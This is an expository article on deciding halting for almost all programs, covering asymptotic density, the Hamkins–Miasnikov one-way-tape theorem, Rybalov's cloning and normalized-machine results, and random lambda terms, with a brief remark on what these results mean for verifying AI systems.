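# Deciding whether typical programs halt, and what that means for verifying AI systems

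## The halting problem and what counts as solving it for almost all programs

The halting problem is the task of deciding whether a given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. It is the best-known undecidable problem in computer science, one that no algorithm answers correctly for every program. Since the early 2000s, mathematicians have also studied a weaker version, in which an algorithm has to solve the problem only for almost all programs, and such algorithms exist for some types of machine. How useful this is for checking real software depends on what "almost all" means and whether it includes the programs people write.

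Mathematicians usually state the problem for Turing machines, the abstract computers that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. Its program is a transition table that lists, for each pair of state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the state to enter next. Modern versions add a halt state, and the machine stops when it enters that state.

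The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with two states. In state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On a blank tape it prints 010101 and so on forever. It is easy to see that the machine never halts, because no line of its table leads to a halt state. For some tables that are only slightly larger, it is much harder to tell whether the machine halts.

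The endless tape matters because a machine with fixed, finite memory must eventually either halt or return to an earlier configuration and so loop forever. In principle, one can therefore decide whether it halts by running it until one of these happens. But a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about three hundred thousand digits, so the wait can be impractically long, and the idealised machine with endless tape is often the better guide to practice.

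### The diagonal argument

Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper contains neither the halting problem nor the familiar proof that it is undecidable, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. The problems he did prove undecidable include a closely related one, whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the proof for halting in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named the problem in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other.

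If an algorithm H could correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input, we could use it to build a program q. Given the text of a program p, q uses H to find out whether p halts on its own text. If H outputs "yes", q loops forever; if H outputs "no", q halts. So q halts on its own text exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is therefore wrong about q, so no such H exists. Halting is also undecidable for programs that start on an empty tape, which most of the results below concern, because a program can first write a fixed input on the tape and then run as before.

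The argument proves that every algorithm fails on some program, but which program that is depends on the algorithm. No single program defeats every algorithm, because any given program either halts or does not, so an algorithm that always outputs "halts" or one that always outputs "does not halt" is right about it. The argument also doesn't establish how many programs an algorithm fails on, but it can be extended by padding q with instructions that it never uses. Each padded copy, run on its own text, defeats H in the same way, so H fails on infinitely many programs. These failures can still make up a vanishing share of all programs.

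Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to program behaviour in general. If some computable functions have a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has that property.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves it on every input. This worst-case standard is a poor guide in other parts of computing. The usual example is the simplex method, an algorithm from the 1940s for linear programming (finding the best allocation of resources under linear constraints). Klee and Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponentially long. Jockusch and Schupp (2016), in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*, note that people run it many hundreds of times a day on scheduling and transport problems, that it almost always finishes very quickly, and that problems like Klee and Minty's do not come up in practice.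 A later algorithm with a guaranteed polynomial running time has not replaced it.

### Measuring "almost all"

Saying that hard programs are rare requires a way to measure sets of programs. The usual measure is asymptotic density. Given a notion of program size, the density of a set is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of programs of size n that belong to it, if that limit exists.

Among the whole numbers, the odd numbers have density 1/2. The powers of two have density zero, although there are infinitely many of them, because their share tends to zero. There are 10 below 1,000, a share of one per cent, and 20 below 1,000,000, a share of 0.002 per cent. Some sets have no density. For example, the share of numbers with an even number of binary digits keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds as one counts upwards.

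The natural measure of a Turing machine's size is its number of states. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider machines with two symbols and n states besides the halt state. The transition table has 2n entries, and each entry specifies one of n + 1 next states, one of two symbols and one of two directions, which allows 4(n + 1) choices. There are therefore (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states, or 64 for one state and 20,736 for two. Because this number is finite for each n, "the share of n-state programs that halt" has a definite meaning, even though nobody can compute it for large n.

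A set of programs is generic if its density is one, and its complement is then negligible. A strongly generic set meets a further condition on speed: the share of programs outside it shrinks exponentially fast, staying below C·σⁿ for some constants C and σ, with σ less than 1. (Some writers ask for a little less. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, require only that the share shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power.)

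How fast the share of exceptions shrinks determines whether a generic set contains nearly all programs of practical sizes. A set is generic whether its share of exceptions at size n is 1/√n or 1/2ⁿ. If the share is 1/√n, one program in ten is an exception at size 100, and one in a hundred at size 10,000. If it is 1/2ⁿ, fewer than one program in 10³⁰ is an exception at size 100.

### Silence and error

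Computability theorists distinguish two kinds of algorithm that solve a problem for almost all inputs. A generic algorithm is never wrong, but it may give no answer on some inputs, provided they form a set of density zero. A coarse algorithm always answers and is wrong only on a set of density zero.

Jockusch and Schupp illustrate generic algorithms with a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to decide whether one can choose pairs, in any order and with repeats allowed, so that the first words and the second words spell the same string when each set is joined in the order chosen. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a) the answer is yes, since a + ba and ab + a both give "aba".

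A simple algorithm checks, for each pair, whether one of the two words is a beginning of the other. If this is true of no pair, it outputs "no", and otherwise it outputs nothing. It is never wrong, because the two joined strings in any solution are identical, so one word of the first pair used must be a beginning of the other. It also answers nearly all large instances. For instances with up to s pairs of words of up to s letters each, Jockusch and Schupp bound the share of unanswered instances by 2s(s + 1)/2ˢ. The bound is about 21 per cent at s = 10, 0.08 per cent at s = 20, and under two in a million at s = 30.

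So an undecidable problem has a fast, strongly generic algorithm. The algorithm is disappointing, though, because it never outputs "yes". Every instance that has a solution lies in the small region where it gives no answer, so it would not help anyone who had reason to think their instances were solvable.

Coarse algorithms can be even less informative. Almost no random instance of Post's puzzle has a solution, so a program that outputs "no" without reading its input is a valid coarse algorithm for it. The same program works for the word problem in any infinite group with finitely many generators. The word problem is to decide whether a given string of generators multiplies out to the identity element. In these groups, strings that equal the identity have density zero, so "no" is almost always right. Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*,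 remark that coarse computability is "not of practical value in providing algorithms" and study it as a measure of how close a set is to being computable.

A generic algorithm can be turned into a coarse one if it prints "don't know" whenever it has no answer, because a guess can replace each "don't know". The method fails if the algorithm instead runs forever on those inputs, because nobody can tell when to start guessing. Jockusch and Schupp proved that some sets have a generic algorithm but no coarse one. They also showed that for some sets with a generic algorithm, no generic algorithm has a decidable set of answered inputs, so none can reliably print "don't know" on every input it fails to answer. In practice, programmers set a time limit and count a late answer as no answer, which loses some answers that would have come.

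Conversely, some sets have a coarse algorithm but no generic one. Let program 1, program 2 and so on be the programs that list numbers. For each e, let the set A contain the first number larger than e² that program e lists, if there is one. Only programs with an index lower than e can contribute members below e², so A has fewer than e members there. A therefore has density zero, and always answering "no" is a coarse algorithm for it. A generic algorithm for A would have to answer "no" correctly for almost every number. A program could then list those numbers, giving an infinite list with no members of A. But A contains a member of every infinite list that a program can produce, so A has no generic algorithm.

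For someone checking software, a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Suppose a checker fails on 1% of 10,000 programs. If it gives no answer on those programs, the reviewer has 9,900 answers to rely on and 100 programs to inspect by hand, run under a time limit or refuse. If it gives wrong answers, the reviewer has 10,000 answers and no indication of which 100 are false. Wrong answers are worse still if the programs come from someone who knows the checker, because that person can look for a program on which it errs. Looking for programs that a never-wrong checker leaves unanswered only produces programs that the reviewer will refuse.

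### Group theory and the black hole

The study of generic sets of inputs came out of computational group theory. Novikov and Boone proved in the 1950s that the word problem is undecidable for some groups with a finite description. In *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks*, Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues (2002) set out to explain their observation that anyone who experiments with such groups on a computer still finds an easy "fast check" that settles most inputs, usually with the answer "no".

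Their method is to simplify the group until the question becomes easy. In some groups, one can count a single generator a, adding one for each a and subtracting one for each inverse of a, and any two strings for the same element give the same total. A string with a nonzero total therefore cannot be the identity. The total for a long random string behaves like the position of a walker who steps left or right at random, and such a walker is rarely exactly at the starting point. The check therefore settles almost all strings, but the share it leaves open shrinks slowly, roughly like 1/√n for strings of length n. If the group instead simplifies to a free group on two or more generators, where a generator cancels only against its own inverse, the share left open shrinks exponentially. Boone's group, whose word problem is undecidable, simplifies to a free group of this kind. A linear-time check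 settles its word problem on a strongly generic set of strings, and the strings that encode the undecidable problem have a special form that random strings hardly ever take.

Kapovich and colleagues show that a very large part of the input space has a fast "no". They acknowledge that a generic algorithm may still be slow, or give no answer, on a particular infinite family of inputs that someone might mainly care about.

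Later writers call the region containing the hard inputs a black hole. *The Conjugacy Problem in Amalgamated Products I* (Borovik, Myasnikov and Remeslennikov, 2009) defines it relative to a particular algorithm, as the complement of a generic set of inputs on which the algorithm runs within its typical time. In applications, the black hole includes inputs on which the algorithm fails, inputs on which it is slow, and inputs whose status is unknown, so an input inside it need not be hard for every method. Hamkins and Miasnikov showed that the halting problem fits this description by proving that, for machines whose tape has a left end, a fast algorithm decides it on a set of density one.

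Whether the halting problem has a generic algorithm depends on how its instances are written down, as two versions due in essence to Jockusch and Schupp show. Both number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the first, the input is a whole number, and the correct answer is "yes" if the number is 2ᵏ and program k halts. An algorithm that outputs "no" for every number that is not a power of two, and is otherwise silent, is a generic algorithm for this version, though it doesn't determine whether any program halts. In the second, each positive number is written as 2ᵏ times an odd number, and the answer is "yes" if program k halts. Program 0 takes up half of all inputs, program 1 a quarter, program 2 an eighth, and so on. A generic algorithm must answer somewhere in each group, since none has density zero, and one correct answer in group k settles whether program k halts. Such an algorithm would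 decide the halting problem for every program, so none exists. Yet a perfect algorithm for either version would give a perfect algorithm for the other.

Practical conventions can have the same effect. Hamkins and Miasnikov mention a C++-like language in which texts with syntax errors count as programs that compute nothing. Far more texts have errors than not, so almost every program is trivial, and all the interesting ones lie in a set of density zero.

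Undecidability is a worst-case result, so it does not by itself imply, as some people claim, that nobody can verify AI systems. But the systems that companies train and deploy may lie either among the typical programs or in the black hole, and a density counted over all programs of a given size does not show where any particular program lies.

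## The Hamkins–Miasnikov proof for machines with a one-way tape

The theorem of Hamkins and Miasnikov, which appeared in the *Notre Dame Journal of Formal Logic* in 2006, states that there is a set B of Turing machine programs with the following properties:

- B has asymptotic density one.
- A polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size) decides whether a given program belongs to B.
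- A polynomial-time algorithm decides, for every program in B, whether it halts.

Because membership in B is decidable, a checker can first test whether a program is in B and print "don't know" if it isn't. Some problems that have a generic algorithm don't allow this.

### The machines and a warm-up

The proof concerns the two-symbol machines counted earlier, with n states besides the halt state. Their tape has a leftmost square and extends infinitely to the right. A machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost square, with a 0 in every square. If it tries to move left from the leftmost square, the head falls off the tape and the machine crashes, which doesn't count as halting.

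Choosing one of the (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs uniformly at random is the same as filling each of the table's 2n entries independently with a random instruction. In each entry, the direction is equally likely to be left or right, and the next state is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 states. The density of a set of programs can therefore be found by calculating probabilities.

A fixed share of these programs never halts because their tables don't contain the halt state. A single entry avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so all 2n entries avoid it with probability (n/(n + 1))^(2n). This is 14.9 per cent for 10 states and 13.7 per cent for 100 states, and it tends to 1/e², about 13.5 per cent. A checker can therefore search the table for the halt state and output "does not halt" if it finds none. This checker is never wrong, decides more than an eighth of all programs of any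 size, and works for any kind of tape.

The same count shows that the other programs have few ways to halt. On average a table contains 2n/(n + 1) instructions that lead to the halt state, which is just under two, however large n is. A machine with 10,000 states has 20,000 instructions, of which about two on average lead to the halt state, and it halts only if it reaches one of them.

### Why almost every program crashes

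The proof fixes a number of steps, k, and lets the number of states, n, grow. In its first step, a random program moves to a random state, which for large n is probably a new one rather than state 1 or the halt state. If the machine has entered only new states so far, it has visited j states by step j, and the chance that it now returns to one of them or halts is (j + 1)/(n + 1). The chance that this happens at any of the first k steps is therefore at most k(k + 3)/(2(n + 1)). For k = 100, this bound is about 51 per cent at 10,000 states and 0.5 per cent at a million, and it tends to zero as n grows. So for any fixed k, almost all programs enter only new states during their first k steps, or until they crash if they crash sooner.

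As long as the machine keeps entering new states, the head moves like a random walk. The machine has not yet used either of the two entries for a new state, so whichever symbol the head scans, it is equally likely to move left or right, independent of all earlier steps. What is written on the tape therefore does not affect the odds of either direction, whereas in a program that does useful work, the head's path depends on what the machine has read and written.

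In 1921, George Pólya proved that a fair random walk on a line returns to its starting point with probability one. The head starts on the leftmost square, and each time it is there, it has an even chance of stepping off the tape. The chance that it is still on the tape after k steps therefore tends to zero as k grows.

To combine these facts, we have to choose k before n. Suppose we want at least 90 per cent of programs to crash before they repeat a state. A fair walk survives 255 steps with a probability just under 5 per cent, so we can take k = 255. The bound on repeated states then falls below 5 per cent once n reaches about 660,000. From that size on, at least 90 per cent of programs crash within 255 steps, without halting or entering any state twice. The same argument works for 99 per cent or any other share below 100, with a larger k and n.

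The decision procedure runs the program until it halts, crashes or enters a state for a second time. One of these must happen within n steps, since there are only n states to visit. The procedure outputs "halts" if the program halts, "does not halt" if it crashes, and "don't know" if it repeats a state. B is the set of programs for which the procedure gives a definite answer. Gilman and colleagues give the same algorithm, except that theirs runs forever when a state repeats. They chose this to keep their definitions simple, and note that "don't know" would be more informative.

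The procedure stops when a state repeats, because the coin tosses may no longer be independent of earlier ones, and the argument about random walks then fails. A repeated state does not prove that the machine is in a loop, because the tape may have changed since the earlier visit.

### How fast the undecided share shrinks

The theorem shows that the undecided share tends to zero, but in practice it also matters how large that share is for machines of a given size. The rough estimate below, which is not a theorem from the paper, uses the chance that a walk survives a given number of steps and the time at which a state first repeats.

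*Fluctuations of Discrete-Time Random Walks* (Denisov and Wachtel, 2026) derives the survival probability from the reflection principle, a classical counting trick. We number the positions so that the edge is at 0 and the head starts at 1. If a path of k steps touches 0 and ends at a position y on the tape, mirroring the part before its first touch gives a path from −1 to y. Every path from −1 to y must cross 0, so each of them arises in this way exactly once. The number of paths that reach y without touching 0 is therefore the number of all paths from 1 to y minus the number of all paths from −1 to y.

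Nearly all the terms cancel when we sum this over all y. For even k, the sum is the probability that a walk with no edge is back at its starting point after k steps. This probability is 252/1024, or 24.6 per cent, for k = 10 and about 8 per cent for k = 100. For large k it is close to √(2/(πk)), or about 0.8/√k. *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013), a review from statistical physics, gives the same rate.

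Estimating when the machine first repeats a state is a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday among 365 days more likely than not. With n states in place of 365 days, the machine takes about 1.25√n steps on average before it repeats a state.

The procedure leaves a program undecided when the head is still on the tape at the first repeat. Substituting k = √n into 0.8/√k gives the fraction of programs left undecided, 0.8·n^(−1/4). Averaging over the possible times of the first repeat barely changes the constant, to 0.82.

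| Number of states | Average steps before a state repeats | Estimated share left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 125 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,250 | 2.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 12,500 | 0.8% |

The share falls to 1 per cent at a little under 50 million states, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten thousand times as many states. This is much slower than the exponential decline that a strongly generic set requires. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) proved in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* that no algorithm for the halting problem can achieve such a decline.

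The estimate applies only to this procedure, and a better checker would leave fewer programs undecided at each size. For example, it could continue past the first repeated state, because the coin tosses remain independent of earlier ones until the machine reads the same symbol in the same state a second time. It could also recognise some simple loops.

### What the typical program does

When n is large, half of all programs crash on their first step, because the head starts at the left end of the tape and the first instruction moves it left. Another eighth crash on the third step and a sixteenth on the fifth. The head can fall off only on an odd-numbered step. About 69 per cent of programs have crashed after five steps and 92 per cent after a hundred. The few that remain tend to run for a very long time. In a fair random walk, the head is certain to fall off eventually, but the average time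 before it does is infinite, which is why the undecided share shrinks so slowly.

The typical program therefore crashes before it computes anything. A program with 10,000 states has 20,000 instructions, and most such programs execute five of them or fewer. The remaining instructions can be anything, including the complete table of a universal machine, which can run any other program, or a search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture. The answer "does not halt" is still correct, because the machine never reaches those instructions.

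The procedure rarely outputs "halts". Until a machine repeats a state, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of halting at each step, and it usually crashes after few steps. By the same kind of estimate, the share of programs that halt before repeating a state is about 1.7·n^(−3/4), or roughly one in 600 at 10,000 states.

These halting programs are also very simple. A program in B never enters a state twice, so it never goes round a loop, and it runs for at most n steps. This excludes almost everything that people would call a computation, such as adding long numbers, sorting a list or searching for a proof. Even the two-state machine that prints 010101 forever is outside B, because it returns to state 1 after two steps. The procedure therefore outputs "don't know" for it.

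### Corollaries

Since almost all programs crash, the set of programs that halt has density zero. Always answering "does not halt" is therefore a valid coarse algorithm for this model. This assumes that a crash does not count as halting. If it did, almost all programs would halt, and the problem would be just as easy.

The proof also works if the tape starts with any other fixed input, because the symbols the head scans don't affect the random walk. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, adds that the proof covers machines that run on their own description.

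Hamkins and Miasnikov's method also answers some questions about all of a program's inputs at once. For almost all programs, it decides whether the domain, the set of inputs on which the program halts, is finite, and whether it is cofinite (contains all but finitely many inputs). Both questions are harder than the halting problem, in the sense that no algorithm could decide them for every program, even with a device that answered every halting question correctly.

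The check is short if the input m is written as a block of m ones. A program run on a tape of all ones almost always crashes. If it visits M squares before crashing, it crashes the same way on every block of M or more ones, because the head never reads past the block. That leaves M shorter blocks, and the program almost always crashes on all of them too. In that case it halts on no input, so its domain is empty, and therefore finite and not cofinite. This argument would fail if inputs were arbitrary strings of 0s and 1s, because the number of different beginnings would double with each new square.

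The proof also extends to other machines with an edge. With an alphabet of s symbols, the head is still equally likely to move either way and the states are still new, so only some constants change. In the warm-up, for example, the share of programs with no instruction leading to the halt state becomes 1/eˢ, or about 5 per cent for three symbols. On a machine with several one-way tapes, the head on each tape follows its own random walk, and the machine crashes when any head falls off. A machine whose head moves on a half-plane also crashes almost always, because the head's distance from the edge changes like a fair walk that sometimes pauses.

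Extra tapes even make the problem easier, because each one adds another edge for a head to fall off. If the heads move independently, a machine with two tapes survives k steps with probability about 0.64/k, and the undecided share falls like 0.8/√n, compared with 0.8·n^(−1/4) for one tape. At 10,000 states this is about 0.8 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

The proof requires left and right moves to be equally likely. If instructions offered two ways of moving right for every way of moving left, the head would drift to the right, and a walk starting on the leftmost square would have a one-half chance of never falling off. The argument would then leave about half of all programs undecided.

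### What the theorem establishes about hard programs

Like Post's puzzle, the halting problem for one-way machines is undecidable but easy on almost every instance. One-way machines can compute everything that machines with a two-way tape can, because they can store the two halves of a two-way tape on alternate squares, so this result does not depend on a weak model of computation.

Valmari calls it "an anomaly stealing the result" when a proof goes through for a reason that has little to do with the phenomenon of interest, and he counts the theorem about one-way tapes as an example. His clearest example is an invented language, SpaciousC++, which is C++ with the extra rule that a program runs normally only if the first half of its characters are spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Programmers can still write anything they like in it, but almost all programs halt immediately, so a simple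 checker can decide whether almost any given program halts.

Valmari is right about the mechanism, though his comparison is a little harsh. He built the flaw into SpaciousC++ on purpose, while the one-way tape is a standard textbook model. In both cases a trivial event happens to nearly every program, and a checker can detect it easily, without analyzing loops, growth or anything else that makes halting difficult to decide. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a checker will do well on programs that avoid this event.

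Programs that people write do avoid running off the end of the tape. Their designers usually have the machine mark the leftmost square, so that the head can turn round when it gets there. Marking the square makes a program atypical, and its first loop takes it out of B. The procedure is never wrong about these programs, but it would return "don't know" on nearly all of them. The density of one describes tables filled in at random. It would apply to another collection of programs only if their heads also wandered without regard to the edge.

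The edge also makes the proof work. Most of these machines "fall off the tape rather quickly", as Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) put it in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. This argument doesn't apply to a two-way tape, for which the question was still open when they wrote.

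## What changes with the machine model or the numbering of states

On a two-way infinite tape the head has no edge to fall off, so the Hamkins–Miasnikov procedure can settle only programs that halt before they repeat a state. Their share of all n-state programs is roughly 1.25/√n, which is about one in 80 at 10,000 states and tends to zero as n grows. On a one-way tape the same procedure settles about 92 per cent of programs with 10,000 states.

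A smaller change to the machine also breaks the proof. In some versions of the one-way model, the program carries on instead of crashing when the head tries to move left from the leftmost square. The proof fails for these machines even though they compute the same functions as the ones that crash. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this unsatisfactory, since a result in computability theory should preferably not depend on the choice of model.

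The proof needs a trap that a random walk is certain to hit, such as an edge. The proof also works on an infinite two-dimensional grid with a single broken square that stops the machine for good, because a fair random walk in two dimensions eventually reaches every square. In three dimensions, a walk that starts next to the broken square has only about a 34 per cent chance of hitting it, so the argument would leave the other programs undecided.

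Hamkins and Miasnikov ask whether their theorem holds for all models of Turing machine, in particular those with two-way tapes (Question 8). They also ask how large a share of programs an algorithm can settle in every model, and whether it can always settle a majority (Question 10). Gilman and colleagues wrote in 2007 that they did not know whether the theorem extends to two-way tapes, and Bienvenu and colleagues still described this as open in 2015. Neither question seems to have been answered since.

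For Question 10, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee only the 1/e², or 13.5 per cent, of programs whose tables never mention the halt state. It is easy to do a little better. Their check searches the whole table, including states that the machine can never enter. A checker can instead start from state 1, follow both instructions of every state it finds, and output "does not halt" if this search never arrives at the halt state. Suppose the search finds a fraction x of the n states. It has then examined 2xn instructions, and the chance that none of them leads to a particular state is close to e^(−2x). The states it misses are exactly those to which none of these instructions leads, so 1 − x = e^(−2x), which gives x ≈ 0.797. The search is as likely to miss the halt state as any other, so this check settles about 20.3 per cent of large programs on any kind of tape. (The calculation is not in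 their paper.)

That is still far from a majority, and to get much further a checker would have to predict what programs do. A two-way machine starts to reuse its states after about 1.25√n steps, and from then on its moves depend on what it has written. On average, two instructions in its table lead to the halt state, and about one keeps the machine in the same state when it reads a 0. If the machine uses the latter while moving out into blank tape, it runs forever. Halting and running forever both look like real possibilities for a large random table, and neither happens to nearly every program within a few steps, unlike the crash on a one-way tape.

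### Clones, and why the exceptions cannot shrink exponentially

Whatever the answer to Question 8, no algorithm can decide halting on any strongly generic set of programs. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, attributes this result to his 2007 paper. The proof uses a technique called cloning.

Let M be a machine with k states. A clone of M is a program with n ≥ k states whose first k states have M's instructions and whose other states can have any instructions. M's instructions lead only to its own k states or the halt state, so the clone never enters the extra states and does exactly what M does. The first k states have 2k table entries, and in a clone each entry must take one particular value out of 4(n + 1) possible values. The share of n-state programs that are clones of M is therefore (4(n + 1))^(−2k).

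The clones of a two-state machine make up one program in 3.7 million at n = 10 and one in 27 billion at n = 100. Their share falls as a fixed power of n, so any exponentially shrinking share eventually drops below it. If an algorithm left one program in 2ⁿ unanswered, the unanswered programs would be too few to include all these clones once n reached 28. For the clones of a 100-state machine, this would happen at about n = 2,700.

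Suppose that an algorithm is never wrong and answers on a strongly generic set. To find out whether M halts, we list the clones of M with k states, k + 1 states, k + 2 states and so on, and run the algorithm on all of them in turns, a few steps at a time, so that it doesn't get stuck on one clone. At some size, the clones outnumber the machines of that size on which the algorithm never answers, so it answers for at least one clone. That answer is also correct for M. Since this would work for every M, it would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

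The argument doesn't depend on the tape, so it also covers two-way machines. It still works under the weaker definition of Gilman and colleagues, which only requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than every power of n, because the share of clones of any one machine shrinks no faster than a fixed power of n.

The argument also gives a lower limit on how many programs an algorithm must leave unanswered. For every algorithm that is never wrong, some machine has no clone that the algorithm ever answers, since otherwise the search above would succeed for every machine. If that machine has k states, the unanswered share is at least (4(n + 1))^(−2k) for every size n ≥ k. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about one in 10⁹²⁰. So the theorem limits how fast the unanswered share can shrink as n grows, but it allows a checker that nobody would ever see fail on a randomly chosen table. The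 Hamkins–Miasnikov procedure leaves 8 per cent undecided at n = 10,000 because the procedure is simple, not because of cloning.

A clone computes the same function as the original, so we can replace halting with any other question about the function that a program computes. For example, if a never-wrong algorithm could tell whether a program's domain is finite on a strongly generic set, running it on clones would answer the question for every program, which contradicts Rice's theorem. Myasnikov and Rybalov proved an analogue of Rice's theorem for strongly generic sets and used it to obtain many more examples. Finiteness of the domain is a useful example because Hamkins and Miasnikov can decide it for almost all one-way programs, so it is decidable on a generic set but not on any strongly generic set.

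Cloning needs only a way to turn each instance of an undecidable problem into a sufficiently large set of instances with the same answer. *Generically undecidable and hard problems* (Rybalov, 2024) generalises the method. It also constructs a problem that is decidable in the ordinary sense, but that no polynomial-time algorithm decides on a generic set. Rybalov uses a different method for this construction because he thinks cloning is unlikely to apply. One obstacle is that searching for a clone that the algorithm answers may take a very long time, which matters in a proof about polynomial time but not in a proof that no algorithm exists.

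### Normalized machines

The clones of M become rarer as n grows only because each of M's entries has more alternatives. In a table with a million states, an entry for state 1 can lead to any of them, but in a clone it must lead to one particular state. If the entries for the early states had a limited number of alternatives however large n was, the share of clones would stop falling.

Rybalov's 2017 paper uses normalized machines, in which the instructions at the beginning of the program may not refer to states with large numbers. As an illustration, suppose that the instructions for state i may lead only to the halt state or to states numbered up to 2i + 1. We can rewrite any machine to obey this rule by going through its table from state 1 and numbering the other states in the order we come across them. The two instructions of state 1 introduce at most two new states, which become 2 and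 3. Those of state 2 introduce at most two more, and so on. We drop any state that we never come across, since the machine cannot enter it. The rewritten machine does exactly what the old one did, so the restricted machines can still compute all the same functions.

Under this rule, an entry for state 1 has 16 possible values and an entry for state 2 has 24, however many states the program has. The clones of a two-state machine therefore make up one in 147,456 programs of any size from five states up. Clones of larger machines are rarer, but their share is also constant once n is large enough. The share of programs that a generic algorithm leaves unanswered tends to zero, so the algorithm must eventually answer for some clone of every machine. The search described above would then decide the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do that, Rybalov concludes that no generic algorithm exists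 for normalized machines, with one-way or two-way tapes.

The Hamkins–Miasnikov procedure is no longer generic for normalized machines. Under the illustrative rule, the first instruction is equally likely to lead to state 1, state 2, state 3 or the halt state. On a one-way tape, half of all programs still crash at the first step. But one in eight moves right and returns to state 1, and the procedure outputs "don't know" for it. Another one in eight halts immediately. The original proof works because a random table with many states sends the machine to a new state almost every time, so the machine has usually crashed before it reuses an instruction. A normalized machine has few states available at the start, so a constant fraction of programs reuse an instruction before they crash.

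Renumbering the states thus reverses the theorem, although it doesn't change what any machine does. Neither way of counting is the correct one. The usual count weights all tables equally, and most tables of size n describe machines that execute only a few instructions, scattered among thousands of others. The normalized count gives much more weight to small machines, each of which makes up a fixed share of the programs of every size.

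Rybalov's theorem doesn't show, though, that checkers do badly on normalized machines. The proof again guarantees only that a checker leaves all the clones of some machine unanswered. If the smallest such machine has 100 states, its clones make up about one program in 10⁵⁰⁰ under the illustrative rule. The unanswered share must be at least this large, but the proof doesn't show that it must be anywhere near large enough to notice.

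The same change of encoding affects problems that don't involve Turing machines. Hilbert's tenth problem is to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers, and no algorithm does this for every equation. Rybalov (2019), in *On generic undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem for polynomial trees*, represents polynomials as trees and proves by cloning that no generic algorithm exists either. Each polynomial P has many clones in this representation, because P + 0·R has the same solutions as P for every polynomial R. When the trees use a fixed set of symbols, their number grows by a roughly constant factor with each added node. For a fixed P, fixing the few nodes outside R therefore reduces the number of trees by only a constant factor, so trees of the form P + 0·R make up a constant share of all trees.

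Word problems show a similar contrast between semigroups and groups. Myasnikov and Rybalov found finitely described semigroups (systems with a multiplication but, in general, no inverses) whose word problem is undecidable on every generic set. The "fast check" works well for groups, and Jockusch and Schupp reported in 2010 that nobody knew of a finitely generated group with such a word problem.

### Random lambda terms and random combinators

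The choice of programming language can reverse the typical behaviour of programs. *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) compares two small languages that are equally powerful. One of them, the lambda calculus, has only variables, function definitions and function applications. The expression λx.t is the function that takes x to t, and running a program means repeatedly replacing an application (λx.t)u by t with u in place of x. A program, or term, is strongly normalizing if this process ends whatever the order of the replacements. No algorithm decides this for every term.

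David and colleagues define the size of a term as the number of its lambdas and applications, so variables add nothing to it. They prove that strongly normalizing terms have density one. This is because of the shape of random terms. A variable can refer to any lambda that encloses it, so a term that opens with many lambdas offers many choices for each variable, and such terms outnumber the others. Almost every term therefore begins with a long row of lambdas, each binding many variables. Further down, lambdas that bind variables rarely occur one directly after another.

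A lambda is binding if its variable occurs in its body. Such terms terminate if their binding lambdas are all nested inside one another. In a replacement in (λx.t)u where x occurs in t, the argument u cannot contain a binding lambda, because that lambda would sit beside λx and not inside it. Copying u into t therefore creates no new binding lambdas, and the replacement removes λx, so each such step lowers their number by one. The remaining steps only discard part of the term, so the process must end. David and colleagues extend this to terms with at most two binding lambdas side by side, under one further condition on the term's form, and show that almost all terms satisfy it. A program can check the condition without running the term, so the result also yields a generic algorithm, whose only possible answer is "terminates".

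The second language, combinatory logic, has no variables. It builds programs by application from three symbols, with the rules that K u v becomes u, S u v w becomes u w (v w), and I u becomes u. Here David and colleagues prove the opposite, that almost no program is strongly normalizing. Any fixed program, such as S I I (S I I), occurs inside almost every large one. S I I (S I I) turns into itself after a few steps, so it can run forever. But in the lambda calculus, any fixed closed term (one with no undefined variables) almost never occurs inside a random term.

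A program that contains S I I (S I I) may still halt, because an evaluator may discard that part before reaching it. If one relies on this pattern alone, the theorem also becomes informative only for very large programs. By David and colleagues' formula, a random program contains the pattern about once per 750,000 applications. About 87 per cent of programs with 100,000 applications lack it, as do 26 per cent of those with a million and fewer than two in a million of those with ten million. Other patterns that never terminate may appear in smaller programs.

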